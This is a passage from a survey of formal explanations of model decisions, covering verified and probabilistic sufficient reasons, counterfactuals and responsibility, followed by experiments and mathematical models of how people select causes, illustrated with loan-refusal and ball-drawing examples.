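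These results all concern the worst case. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that the difficulty of computing an explanation measures how well people understand it. Researchers in this area mostly assume that shorter explanations are easier to understand, which *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) calls a "well-established principle".

### Larger networks and weaker guarantees

Newer methods work on much larger networks than those of 2018, but they guarantee less. They let each pixel outside the explanation move only a small distance ε from its original value, rather than take any value. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines minimal sufficient explanations in this way. If ε is 0.05 and brightness runs from 0 to 1, a set of pixels is sufficient when no change of up to 0.05 in each of the others can alter the label. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, such as painting over those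 other pixels. The size of the explanation also depends on ε. When ε is zero, no pixel can change, so the empty set is sufficient for every prediction. Comparing explanation sizes between studies that used different values of ε is therefore misleading.

Freeing many pixels at once can save time, but testing each one separately doesn't show that they can be freed together. In the loan example, the applicant's missed payment, debt and collateral each make no difference when the other two flags are fixed, but freeing all three would allow an approval.

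Boumazouza and colleagues deal with this by adding up the pixels' worst-case effects. Their program, FAME, computes a bound on how much each pixel could reduce the predicted label's lead over a rival label. It can safely free any group of pixels whose bounds add up to less than that lead. Choosing the largest such group resembles the knapsack problem, and FAME does it greedily, taking the least risky pixel first. It then recalculates the bounds and tries to free more pixels. Because the bounds are conservative, the explanation may retain pixels that a more exact solver would have freed.

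Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, an earlier program that frees pixels in batches and checks each batch with an exact solver. The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time, first for VeriX+ alone and then for FAME followed by VeriX+:

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 14 s | 224 features, 14 s |
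| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 57 s | 114 features, 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 138 s |

The paper describes the reductions in size as consistent, but in the third row the explanations became longer. On a deeper network that classifies colour photographs of 1,024 pixels, the exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME's main procedure took about 32 minutes per image and freed 476 pixels on average, which leaves more than half the picture in the explanation. The complete program adds a final check of the remaining pixels, but its reported average is only 241 free pixels. Since the check can only free more pixels, the two averages presumably cover different images.

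At this scale, we often don't know whether an explanation is minimal. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) used their accelerated program, FaVeX, to compute explanations of the standard kind for a network with about 230,000 units, allowing the solver 60 seconds per question. For colour photographs, the program still took more than seven hours per image and kept 731 features on average. In these runs, the solver never found an input that changed the decision. The program kept each of these features because the solver ran out of time, so any of them might have been irrelevant.

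Their alternative reports this uncertainty by separating the features for which the solver found a change of label from those it could not decide. It also lets the undecided features keep varying in later questions, which makes changes of label easier to find. On the same network and images, this took under two hours and gave 467 features of the first kind and 266 undecided ones, averaged over only three images. The explanations were therefore still long. For small networks, where the solver usually finishes, FaVeX was up to 16 times faster than earlier methods.

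### Sufficient most of the time

A guarantee against every possible input may be more than anyone needs. If one applicant in a thousand could have the same debt and still get approved, the debt is nearly a sufficient reason. To allow for this, choose a threshold δ and call S *sufficient with probability at least δ* if

Pr[ f(x_S, Z) = f(x) ] ≥ δ,

where x_S means that the features in S keep their values, and Z stands for random values of the others. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) treats the share of completions that keep the decision, a completion being one way of filling in the free features, as a generalisation of the question whether a set is sufficient. Barceló and colleagues count completions as if every value were equally likely. One can instead draw the values from a *reference distribution*, which is the set of typical inputs against which one measures a feature's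 contribution.

The choice matters a great deal for the loan. With high debt fixed, an applicant escapes refusal only if she has neither of the other flags. At the lender's frequencies the chance of that is 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%. The same calculation for each flag gives:

| Flag fixed | Chance of refusal at the lender's frequencies | Chance of refusal if all values are equally likely | Share of applicants with the flag |
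|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 97.5% | 75% | 5% |
| High debt | 95.25% | 75% | 50% |
| No collateral | 52.5% | 75% | 95% |

If δ is 0.95, the explanation needs only one flag, either the missed payment or the debt. If δ is 0.97, only the missed payment is enough by itself. It passes both thresholds because nearly all applicants lack collateral, so a second flag is almost always present. If the values were equally likely, no single flag would pass either threshold.

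Anchors, developed by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, is an early method of this kind. Shih and colleagues describe an anchor as a part of the input that makes the same label highly likely however the rest is filled in, and see it as a probabilistic extension of their own explanations. An anchor's *precision* is the share of inputs meeting its conditions that get the same decision, like the chances of refusal in the table. Its *coverage* is the share of all inputs that meet its conditions. Anchors estimates precision by sampling, so it needs no access to the model's internals, and it selects for wide coverage among sufficiently precise candidates. At a precision threshold of 0.95 and with the lender's frequencies, it should therefore choose the debt, which covers half of all applicants, over the missed payment, which covers one in 20.

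The three pairs also differ in coverage, though each has a precision of 100%. About 47.5% of applicants have high debt and no collateral, while 4.75% have a missed payment and no collateral, and 2.5% have a missed payment and high debt. Choosing the pair with the highest coverage therefore leaves out the missed payment. This is nearly the opposite of Hart and Honoré's preference for the abnormal condition. An anchor is useful as a rule for predicting other decisions, and it applies to more of them when its conditions are common.

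Sampling requires many samples when the precision is close to the threshold. The debt's precision is 95.25%, only a quarter of a percentage point above 95%, so the program would need about 29,000 samples to be reasonably confident that the debt passes, with a margin of two standard errors. Calculating the precision exactly is also hard, because counting completions is #P-complete for both linear models and networks. Barceló and colleagues show that a fast algorithm can approximate the count as closely as one likes for linear models but, under standard assumptions, not for networks.

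The relaxation also invalidates the argument that one pass of deletion is enough. Under the strict definition, adding features to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient. Another refused applicant has high debt and no collateral but has never missed a payment. Holding her debt fixed gives a 95.25% chance of refusal. Holding her clean payment record fixed as well lowers this to 95%, because the record counts in her favour. So a larger set can fail where a smaller one passes, and a program that frees one feature at a time may stop too early.

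### The fewest changes that would alter the decision

The applicant may care more about what would have prevented her refusal than about what guaranteed it. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) calls a set of features *contrastive* if changing their values, while leaving the others as they are, can alter the decision. A *counterfactual explanation* also gives the new values. The applicant with all three flags would be approved if any two of them were changed, but changing only one would not be enough.

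With yes/no features one can simply count the changes. Income and debt are amounts, though, and counting is awkward for optimisation methods that work by small adjustments. A well-known method by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell therefore searches for an input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the output the person wants and λ sets how much weight getting it has. The distance d adds up the absolute changes in the features, each scaled by how much that feature usually varies. This term keeps x′ close to x, and it also tends to produce *sparse* answers, in which only a few features change.

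For example, suppose a score has to rise by 1, and it rises by 2 for each unit of one feature and by 1 for each unit of another. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes, the smallest change that works raises the first feature by 0.5 and leaves the second alone. If distance is the sum of the squared changes, the smallest change raises them by 0.4 and 0.2. Squaring penalizes one large change more than two small ones, so it spreads the change over both features. A later program called DiCE returns several counterfactuals and favors ones that differ from one another and stay close to the input. None of these criteria rules out an unrealistic sparse change, such as a doubled income with the same job.

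Sparse changes and sufficient reasons determine each other. If changing a set of features T can alter the decision, T must share a feature with every sufficient reason, because any reason left unchanged would guarantee the decision. Conversely, if T shares a feature with every sufficient reason, the features outside T contain no complete sufficient reason, so they don't guarantee the decision and some change to T will alter it. The minimal contrastive sets are therefore exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient reasons. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the minimal sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive sets. The search for a smallest reason relies on this relationship when it builds up its list of counterexamples.

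In the admissions example, the three reasons were (1) work experience and grades; (2) work experience, the first application and the exam; and (3) the first application, the exam and grades. No single feature appears in all three, so no single change would have kept the applicant out. Changing any of five pairs of features would have. The only pair that fails is the first application and the exam, because work experience and grades would remain, and they are sufficient. The minimal changes for this applicant all have the same length, although the reasons have two different lengths. In other cases, the minimal changes differ in length.

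For the loan, the sufficient reasons are the three pairs of flags. Any two flags include at least one from each pair, but a single flag does not, because it is not in the pair made up of the other two. The minimal changes are therefore the same three pairs.

Although one list determines the other, they are not equally easy to use. Barceló and colleagues show that for a decision tree, finding the fewest changes is quick, even though finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete. To find the fewest changes, a program can work up from the leaves, recording at each branching point the smallest number of features that would have to change for the input to reach a different decision. For networks, the fewest changes are hard to find, especially when the network is deep. Barceló and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the network's weights and about complexity theory,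 the problem is harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of six.

### Responsibility

Instead of choosing one pair, an explainer could score each flag for its part in the refusal. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is such a score. It equals 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make a cause decisive. *Responsibility and Blame* illustrates it with elections. If a candidate wins 6–5, every vote for her is decisive, so N is 0 and each of those voters has responsibility 1. If she wins 11–0, five other voters would have to change sides before any single vote became decisive, so N is 5 and each voter has responsibility 1/6.

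For rules like the lender's, in which extra flags never help an applicant, the N + 1 in the formula is the size of the smallest minimal set of changes that includes the cause. Each of the applicant's three flags belongs to two minimal pairs and to no smaller minimal set, so each has a responsibility of 1/2.

The measure ignores how many such sets a cause belongs to. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example in which player 3 can determine the outcome together with either player 1 or player 2. Each player has responsibility 1/2, although player 3 is indispensable and the other two can replace each other. The paper proposes using the Shapley value instead, a formula from game theory that credits each player with the average difference it makes as players join a group in random order. Player 3 would then receive 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. The Shapley value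 gives each of the lender's flags 1/3, since every flag belongs to exactly two of the three pairs.

Chockler and Halpern also define *blame*, the responsibility someone could expect to bear, given what they know. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, describes a firing squad of ten marksmen who don't know which of them has the only live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Averaging over uncertainty can distinguish causes that have equal responsibility, but not for a lender that has the applicant's whole file, because the lender has no uncertainty to average over.

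So the lender could send any of three letters, each naming two flags. All three would be true, and none could drop a flag without losing the guarantee, so the lender can send whichever suits it. Minimality rules out a letter with an unnecessary flag, but it gives no reason to prefer one of these letters to another. In practice, a program chooses by the order in which it frees the flags, the way it breaks ties or a preference for coverage.

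One definition always yields a single answer. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) considers sets of features whose values settle the decision for every input. If two sets have this property, so do the features they share, which means there is exactly one minimal set. For the lender's rule, that set contains all three flags, because each decides the outcome for some applicant.

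## How unusualness affects which causes people name

The lender has no logical reason to prefer one of its three letters. But when people explain things to each other, they prefer some causes to others, partly because of how usual each cause was. Psychologists have tested this since the early 1980s. Early results suggested that people name whatever was unusual, but later experiments showed that whether they do depends on how the causes combine.

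### The unusual route and the faulty seals

In one version of Kahneman and Tversky's story, Mr Jones left work at his usual time but took an unusual route home. In the other, he took his usual route but left early. Participants imagined how his family would finish a sentence beginning "If only". They tended to undo whichever detail was unusual in the version they had read. In both versions, the truck hit him only because he was on that road at that minute, so his route and his departure time mattered equally.

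The event people wish away may differ from the one they call the cause. Someone who wishes that Mr Jones had taken his usual road may still say that the teenager caused the crash. In 1986 Hilton and Ben Slugoski proposed a theory of explanation, the *abnormal conditions model*, which turned Hart and Honoré's observations about lawyers into a psychological hypothesis. According to the model, people compare the case with normal ones and pick as the cause a condition that was necessary for the outcome and is missing from the normal cases.

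The space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986. The explosion required both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but the faulty seals are the better explanation because most shuttles do not have them, while oxygen is present at every launch. The other launches are the basis for comparison here, like the reference class in Hesslow's account.

Oxygen may be too easy an example, because people may not consider it a cause of fire in the first place. In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward cites an experiment by Patricia Cheng and Laura Novick in which people did not count a factor that is always present as a cause. He prefers to compare lightning with dry leaves, since both plainly contribute to a forest fire and people still name the lightning as the cause.

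### Breaking a rule

An action can also be abnormal because the person should not have done it. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser tested this in 2008 with a story that Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) reprint in *Normality and actual causal strength*. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups regularly take pens anyway, despite her reminders. One Monday an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day she needs to write down an important message and has no pens left.

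Participants tended to say that Professor Smith had caused the problem. Jonathan Phillips and colleagues later changed the story so that professors were allowed to take pens too, and participants were significantly less likely to say so. Professors habitually take pens in both versions, so the change in the rule explains the difference.

Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby separated breaking a rule from doing something rare. In their version, the assistants are allowed to take pens but never do, and the professors are not allowed to but always do. On the whole, people still said that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not, which frequency alone would not predict, since the assistant's act was the rare one.

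The rule need not be one everybody accepts. Fiery Cushman and colleagues asked participants with opposing moral views about abortion and euthanasia to judge people who carried out these acts. The participants' causal judgments differed in the same way as their moral judgments.

### One person's misconduct and another person's part

In *Carter v. Towne* (1870), a seller had sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could reach it, and the child found it and was injured. The court held that the seller could not count as the cause of the injuries because the two women had been negligent. It reduced the seller's part because of what other people did after the sale.

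Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015), in *Causal superseding*, looked for the same effect in ordinary judgments. It is now usually called *supersession*: when an outcome needs two causes, people judge one of them to be weaker if the other is abnormal. In each of their four experiments, one cause stayed the same and the other was either normal or abnormal. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the unchanged cause had brought about the outcome. The table gives the average ratings, with the number of people recruited for each experiment:

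| Story | Other cause normal | Other cause abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Bookends, both needed (60 people) | 4.40 | 3.37 |
| Shared computer, both needed (120 people) | 4.12 | 2.13 |
| Motion detector, both needed (240 people across both versions) | 4.11 | 2.46 |
| Motion detector, either enough | 4.62 | 4.53 |
| Coin and dice, both needed (120 people across both versions) | 5.19 | 2.88 |
| Coin and dice, either enough | 4.27 | 4.46 |

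In the first story, Sue buys the left half of a pair of bookends and Bill either buys or steals the right half. People gave Sue less credit for the complete pair when Bill stole his half. But they also thought the outcome was worse, although Kominsky and colleagues had meant it to be neutral. Participants rated the goodness of owning the pair at 5.70 out of 7 when Bill paid for his half and 2.93 when he stole it. They might therefore have played down Sue's part to excuse her.

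The second experiment made that explanation less likely. Billy and Suzy log on to a central computer at the same moment, which unexpectedly deletes some e-mails. Billy is either allowed or forbidden to log on then. For half the participants, the e-mails held important customer information. For the rest, they contained dangerous viruses, so the deletion was beneficial and nobody needed an excuse for it. Even in the virus version, Suzy's rating fell from 4.27 when Billy followed the rule to 2.90 when he broke it.

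The last two experiments compared conjunctive structures, where both causes are necessary, with disjunctive ones, where one is enough. Billy and Suzy walk into a room with a motion detector that goes off for two people in one version and for one person in the other. In the coin-and-dice story, nobody does anything wrong. Alex must get heads and, depending on the version, roll more than 2 with two dice, which happens 35 times out of 36, or more than 11, which happens once in 36. Supersession appeared only in the conjunctive structures.

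Kominsky and colleagues explain this by proposing that when Billy breaks a rule, people imagine what would have happened if he had obeyed it. If the detector needs two people to go off, it would have stayed silent, so Suzy's arrival seems to have mattered only because Billy broke the rule. If it needs only one person, Suzy would have set it off anyway. The same reasoning fits the gunpowder seller, whose sale led to an injury only because the women were careless.

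Earlier studies had found that people can hold each of several necessary causes fully responsible. Kominsky and colleagues therefore reject the alternative explanation that people divide a fixed amount of causality among causes, so that Suzy must lose whatever Billy gains.

### When either cause would have been enough

Icard and colleagues used the same kind of story but asked about the cause that varied. Their first experiment was about broken rules and their second about unlikely events. Each experiment used four stories and had 480 participants, who each read one version of one story.

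In one story from the second experiment, Professor Smith needs new computers and applies to two university committees, the IT committee and the department's budget committee. The budget committee either almost always or almost never approves applications. This time both committees approve, and she gets her computers. In the conjunctive version she needed both approvals, and in the disjunctive version one would have been enough. Participants rated how far they agreed that the budget committee's approval caused her to get them. These are the average ratings across all four stories in each experiment, again from 1 to 7:

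| What made the cause abnormal | Both needed: normal | Both needed: abnormal | Either enough: normal | Either enough: abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It broke a rule (426 people) | 3.37 | 5.61 | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| It was unlikely (370 people) | 4.58 | 5.58 | 4.67 | 3.89 |

When both causes were necessary, people rated a cause higher if it was abnormal (abnormal inflation). When either was enough, they rated an abnormal cause lower (abnormal deflation). For example, a committee that almost never says yes gets more credit for the computers if its approval was necessary, and less if the other committee could have provided them alone.

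People therefore tend to cite the rarest cause only when the outcome needed every cause. When any one cause would have been enough, they lean towards the more common one. Kirfel and colleagues found the same reversal when participants had to choose between two causes.

Deflation was less well established than inflation in 2017. The drops were 0.93 and 0.78 points, and the second experiment excluded 110 of its 480 participants for failing questions about the story. Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, then found both effects in much larger samples. In their experiments, Joe draws one ball from each of two boxes and wins a dollar if the first is green and the second is blue. In the disjunctive version, either colour is enough. About 1,000 people took part in each version, and the chance of drawing each colour varied from 10%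 to 100%.

Making green rarer raised the green ball's rating when Joe needed both colours and lowered it when he needed only one. The increase was much weaker when the chance of green was between 30% and 80%, so modest differences in frequency may not affect people's choices much. When either colour was enough, people rated the green ball slightly higher if blue was rare, whereas Kominsky and colleagues had earlier found no effect of the other cause. The effect was small and could easily have gone undetected in an experiment with 120 people.

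The lender's applicants show how the choice of cause depends on the causal structure. The applicant with a missed payment and high debt was refused only because both flags were present, so people would tend to name the missed payment, which is rarer. If the lender refused anyone with even one flag, people would be more likely to name the debt. The applicant with all three flags fits neither case, because any two flags were enough for refusal but one was not. Icard and colleagues say that researchers still need to test structures with more causes and other rules for combining them.

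Unusualness also seems to matter only among events that contributed to the outcome. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and breaks it. Woodward reports then-unpublished experiments by Cheng and colleagues on simulated collisions with this structure. People gave the highest possible rating to the event that produced the outcome and zero to the one that came too late, regardless of how often each kind of event usually happened.

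### Rarity, wrongdoing and malfunction

A *statistical norm* is a fact about what usually happens. A sunny winter in Oregon violates a statistical norm, though nobody is at fault. A *prescriptive norm* concerns how things ought to be. Someone may believe that the police should respect a suspect's rights but seldom do. That person would consider a violation wrong but not surprising.

Prescriptive norms include moral rules, laws, workplace policies and *functional norms*, which concern how a thing is supposed to work. Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe described a machine that short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery, and the red wire is supposed to stay away from it. When both touch it, people tend to say that the red wire caused the short circuit, even though it violated a functional norm rather than a moral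 one.

The stories in Icard and colleagues' first experiment mixed several kinds of rule. In one, a character steals from a friend, which is both immoral and illegal. In others, he ignores a signal or violates company policy. Deflation did not differ significantly between stories, but inflation did, mainly because it was smaller in the one story with a good outcome, in which the character's wrongdoing helps start a car. These experiments were not designed to separate law from morality, so they do not show whether a purely legal offence, such as selling on a forbidden day, has the same effect as a moral wrong.

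Wrongdoing and rarity change judgments in the same direction in both structures, but possibly by different amounts. When both causes were necessary, breaking a rule added 2.24 points to a cause's rating and being unlikely added 1.00. But the stories were different, and there is no common scale for comparing how abnormal "forbidden" and "almost never" are. Roxborough and Cumby's result is more direct evidence that a rule can outweigh frequency, although it comes from a single story about pens.

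The two kinds of norm seemed to have different effects when experimenters asked about tools. Earlier studies had found that when someone acts immorally, people judge that person to be more of a cause, but not the object the person used. That could mean that prescriptive norms affect only judgments about beings who can be at fault. Kominsky and Phillips (2019), in *Immoral professors and malfunctioning tools*, argued that a tool used by a wrongdoer may be working perfectly, and so violates no norm of its own. When they tested malfunctioning tools, people judged the tools much as they judge immoral agents.

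### Blame, accountability or a place to intervene

Researchers disagree about why the effect exists, and the explanations differ on whether it is a mistake.

The psychologist Mark Alicke attributes this effect to blame. He argues that people want to hold wrongdoers responsible and exaggerate their causal role to justify it. In his best-known experiment, a driver named John has an accident while speeding home. Some participants read that he was hurrying because he wanted to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and others that he wanted to hide a vial of cocaine. Those who read about the cocaine were more likely to name John as the cause, although his reason for hurrying made no difference to how the cars collided. If Alicke is right, people are making an error, because their dislike of someone distorts their view of what happened.

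The same motive would explain why wrongdoing produced less inflation when it helped to start a car. Icard and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to give a bad person credit for something good. In their results, breaking a rule raised ratings on average across both structures, but being unlikely did not. This is what one would expect if blame added to a more general effect of abnormality.

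But blame cannot be the whole explanation, because people don't blame dice, and an unlikely roll of twelve still reduced the coin's rating by more than two points. Deflation is even harder to explain with Alicke's account. When either person's act was enough, people judged the one who broke the rule to be *less* of a cause than if he had obeyed it. A wish to blame him should have made them judge him more of a cause.

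Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann think that the word "cause" is ambiguous in these studies. Someone who asks "Who caused the problem?" may want to know which events produced it or who should answer for it. Participants who take the question to be about accountability are right to name the professor, because he is the one who should have left the pens alone. On this view, researchers are mistaken when they read that answer as a judgment about causation.

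If so, the effect should disappear when the question is clearly about how things work. In *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions* (2015), Samland and Waldmann had participants learn the causal relations from a series of cases instead of from a story, and the norms no longer influenced their judgments. Accountability would also explain why, as *MoCa* notes, people's choice of cause depends on what the person involved knew, since ignorance can excuse someone without changing the effects of their act.

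Accountability explains the other results less well, because a ball drawn from a box or a broken tool cannot be held accountable. It also has trouble explaining deflation. Billy may be less accountable for the alarm because Suzy would have set it off anyway, but that is equally true when he has permission to be in the room, so it does not explain why breaking the rule lowers his rating. Samland and Waldmann may still be right about some of the moral stories, in which participants had little reason to separate the two meanings.

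Hitchcock and Knobe argued in 2009 that the habit of naming abnormal causes is useful because it directs people to good places to intervene. When something abnormal happens, people imagine the normal event in its place and ask whether the outcome would have changed. The receptionist could prevent the next shortage by stopping either the assistants or the professors from taking pens, but to stop the professors she only has to enforce an existing rule. Similarly, engineers can replace a shuttle's seals but can't change the atmosphere.

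This also explains deflation. If one person is enough to set off the motion detector and Suzy comes in every morning, keeping Billy out will not prevent the alarm. Someone who wants fewer alarms should start with Suzy, the normal cause. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard's account of what listeners need from an explanation rests on a similar idea of usefulness.

The support for this view is indirect, since it comes mostly from how well people's judgments match what would be useful. Woodward finds the match imperfect. If the goal is to find the best intervention, people sometimes select causes they should not and overlook ones they should select. His own forest fire example can serve as a counterexample to preferring the abnormal cause, because lightning is rarer than dry leaves, but a forester can clear leaves and cannot stop lightning. On Hitchcock and Knobe's view, then, preferring abnormal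 causes is a sensible habit that can still be wrong in a particular case.

Whether the preference is an error also depends on what people mean when they single out one cause. The philosopher David Lewis, like Mill, saw no principle in the practice and wrote in 1973, "I have nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination" (quoted in Woodward). The experiments show that the practice is more systematic than Lewis supposed. They do not show that some causes really are more causal than others, a conclusion that Bebb and Beebee warn would be much too hasty.

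The claim that "the professor caused the problem" can be true if it means only that the professor's act is the one worth mentioning, but it is false if it means that the assistant's pen made no difference, because the receptionist would have had a pen if either of them had left one. Woodward expects people who favour one cause to agree that the other was also a cause, but he knew of no published experiment that had asked them.

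## Mathematical models of how people choose causes

The experiments show that rarity makes people more likely to choose a cause when every cause was needed, and less likely when any one was enough. They do not show how large this effect should be, or which cause people should choose when there are three and any two would be enough. Several researchers have built mathematical models that rank or score causes, so that the models' predictions for such cases can be compared with people's judgments. In the three models that follow, people judge a cause by imagining how things could have gone differently. The models differ in which alternatives people imagine and how they use them.

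Joe's game with the two boxes is a convenient test case. Suppose he has a 10% chance of drawing a green ball from the left box and a 90% chance of drawing a blue ball from the right, and he draws both.

### Ranking causes by the most normal alternative

The model in Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock's *Graded Causation and Defaults* starts from Halpern and Pearl's full definition of an actual cause, which has a step that Miller's informal version leaves out. This step allows other events to be changed when testing whether an outcome depends on a cause, as long as the cause would still have produced the outcome after those changes. Suppose lightning and an arsonist's match each suffice to start a forest fire, and both occur. Removing the match alone would not prevent the fire. But without the lightning, the fire depends on the match, so the match is an actual cause. By the same reasoning,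 so is the lightning.

Halpern and Hitchcock call a world that passes this test a *witness* for the cause. In a witness, the cause is absent and the outcome does not happen. They rank worlds by how normal they are, and count an event as a cause only if it has a witness at least as normal as the actual world. Among the events that pass, the better cause is the one whose most normal witness, its *best witness*, ranks higher.

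In the conjunctive game, the witness for the green ball is a world in which Joe draws blue but not green. If we rank worlds by probability, this world is more normal (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) than the actual one (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09), so the green ball counts as a cause. The witness for the blue ball is a world in which he draws green but not blue. Its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes it less normal than the actual world, so the blue ball does not count as a cause. Similarly, when someone lights a match, the oxygen does not count as a cause of the fire, because a world without oxygen is less normal than a world with a fire.

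*Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015), which restates the model, notes that normality is meant to cover both statistical and normative judgments, so the ranking does not have to consist of probabilities. In the story about the receptionist's pens, a world in which the professor does not take a pen is more normal than one in which the assistant does not, because only the professor is breaking a rule. On a scale from −3 to +3, Knobe and Fraser's participants rated the professor 2.2 as a cause and the assistant −1.2.

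A later study by Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose supports the idea that people compare causes. On a scale from 1 to 7, the professor's average causal rating fell from 4.05 to 3.00 when the story allowed him to take pens. The assistant's rose from 2.51 to 3.53, although the assistant's act was the same.

The model can also explain why remote causes seem weak. Halpern and Hitchcock describe an Irish case of 1877 in which a lit match ignited a cask of rum on a ship. The ship burned, its insurer suffered a large loss, and a ruined insurance executive killed himself. His widow sued, and the court ruled that the match was not a cause of his death. The death depended on the match only because rum was nearby, other flammable material was near the rum, the ship was insured with that company, and the executive was mentally unstable. Any witness for the match has to keep all four unusual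 conditions. A witness for the insurer's loss has to keep only the executive's mental instability, so it is more normal, and the loss is the better cause.

Because the model leaves the ranking of normality open, people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the cause. Suppose a neighbour does not water someone's flowers during a heatwave and the flowers die. A philosopher who thinks that failing to act is never a cause can rank inaction as more normal than action. One who thinks that whether it is a cause depends on the neighbour's duties can rank watering as more normal if the neighbour had promised to do it. The model therefore describes disagreements well but predicts answers poorly, unless something outside it fixes the ranking first. The rule that makes an act abnormal must also be identifiable before anyone judges the cause. A rule such as "don't cause problems" would make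 the reasoning circular, because applying it already requires a judgement about the cause.

Halpern and Hitchcock make actual causation depend on norms, which some readers may object to. They reply that the equations of a causal model are objective, but that people are wrong to expect the same of actual causation, because it is a matter of holding some event responsible after the fact. The more usual view is that the oxygen was an actual cause and people just don't mention it. Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking would fit this view if it only ordered the causes, but they also require a witness to be at least as normal as the actual world, which rules out the oxygen as a cause.

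The model works less well for the disjunctive game. To show that either ball made a difference, we have to imagine a world in which neither was drawn. Because the two causes share this witness, the model must rank them equally. With the numbers above, the imagined world has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, the same as the actual world, so both balls just qualify as causes. Under Halpern and Hitchcock's own guideline, the two worlds are incomparable because each has one typical and one untypical draw, so neither ball is a cause. Either way, the model cannot predict that people will favour the more common ball.

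### Necessary this time or sufficient in general

Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Joshua Knobe proposed a model that correctly predicts the reversal. In their model, someone judging whether the green ball caused Joe's win imagines him drawing from the left box again. If they imagine him missing green, they ask whether he would still have won with everything else unchanged, which tests whether green was *necessary*. If they imagine him drawing green, they let the draw from the other box vary and ask whether he would win, which tests whether green is *sufficient*.

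Morris and colleagues turned this into a simple formula by assuming that people imagine each draw as often as it would really happen. For the focal cause, the one being judged, the score is

(1 − P(focal)) × necessity + P(focal) × sufficiency.

In the conjunctive game, green was certainly necessary, so necessity is 1. It is sufficient only when Joe also draws blue, so sufficiency is the probability of the other cause. The score becomes

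1 − P(focal) × (1 − P(other)).

The green ball scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, and the blue ball scores 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. In the disjunctive game, green was not necessary, because Joe had also drawn blue, but it would always be sufficient. With necessity at 0 and sufficiency at 1, the score equals P(focal), which is 0.10 for green and 0.90 for blue.

Supersession also follows from the formula. If the chance of green is 50% and Joe needs both colours, green scores 0.95 when the chance of blue is 90% and 0.55 when it is 10%. When either colour is enough, the probability of blue drops out of the formula, so it should not affect green's score.

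Icard and colleagues did not claim that people imagine events exactly as often as they happen. Other influences, which could include a broken rule, may also bring an alternative to mind. The same model can therefore cover both immoral acts and unlikely ones, but nobody can work out the "probability" of an immoral act by counting, as they can with the balls in a box.

### Correlation across imagined worlds

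Quillien (2020), in *When do we think that X caused Y?*, started instead from the idea that causal judgment exists to pick out *portable* causes. A cause is portable if its effect does not depend too much on the particular circumstances of one occasion. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, combined his model with an account of which alternatives people imagine, and called the result the *counterfactual effect size model*.

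The first step is to sample imagined worlds. People asked how Joe's game could have gone differently do not just imagine a fresh game with the same boxes. They tend to imagine something likely that is also close to what happened. Following earlier work by Lucas and Charles Kemp, the model assumes that each event keeps its actual value with probability *s* and otherwise takes a new value at its usual frequency. An event that did occur therefore occurs in an imagined world with probability

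s + (1 − s) × P.

If *s* is 0.5, the green ball appears in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% of imagined worlds, although only 10% of real draws are green. If *s* is 0, people ignore what happened and resample from the ordinary probabilities.

The second step is to measure how closely the cause and the outcome go together in those worlds. In simple cases such as Joe's game, the measure is the ordinary correlation, which is 1 if the two always occur together and are always absent together, and 0 if they are unrelated. With *s* at 0, a thousand imagined games would on average look like this:

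| Draw | Games | Won if both needed | Won if either enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and blue | 90 | yes | yes |
| Green only | 10 | no | yes |
| Blue only | 810 | no | yes |
| Neither | 90 | no | no |

When Joe needs both colours, he wins 90 of the 100 games with a green ball and none of the 900 without one, so green is a very good guide to whether he wins. Blue is a poor guide, because he draws it in 900 games and wins only 90 of them. The general formula for two independent causes that are both needed is

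√[ P(other) × (1 − P(focal)) / (1 − P(focal) × P(other)) ].

For green this is √(0.81/0.91) = 0.94, and for blue √(0.01/0.91) = 0.10. When either colour is enough, the formula becomes

√[ P(focal) × (1 − P(other)) / P(outcome) ],

where P(outcome) is the chance of winning, here 0.91. The two scores change places exactly. Anchoring the imagined worlds to the real one alters the numbers but not the order. The last row below uses *s* = 0.73, the value that best fitted Quillien and Lucas's own experiments:

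| Model | Both needed: green (10%) | Both needed: blue (90%) | Either enough: green | Either enough: blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
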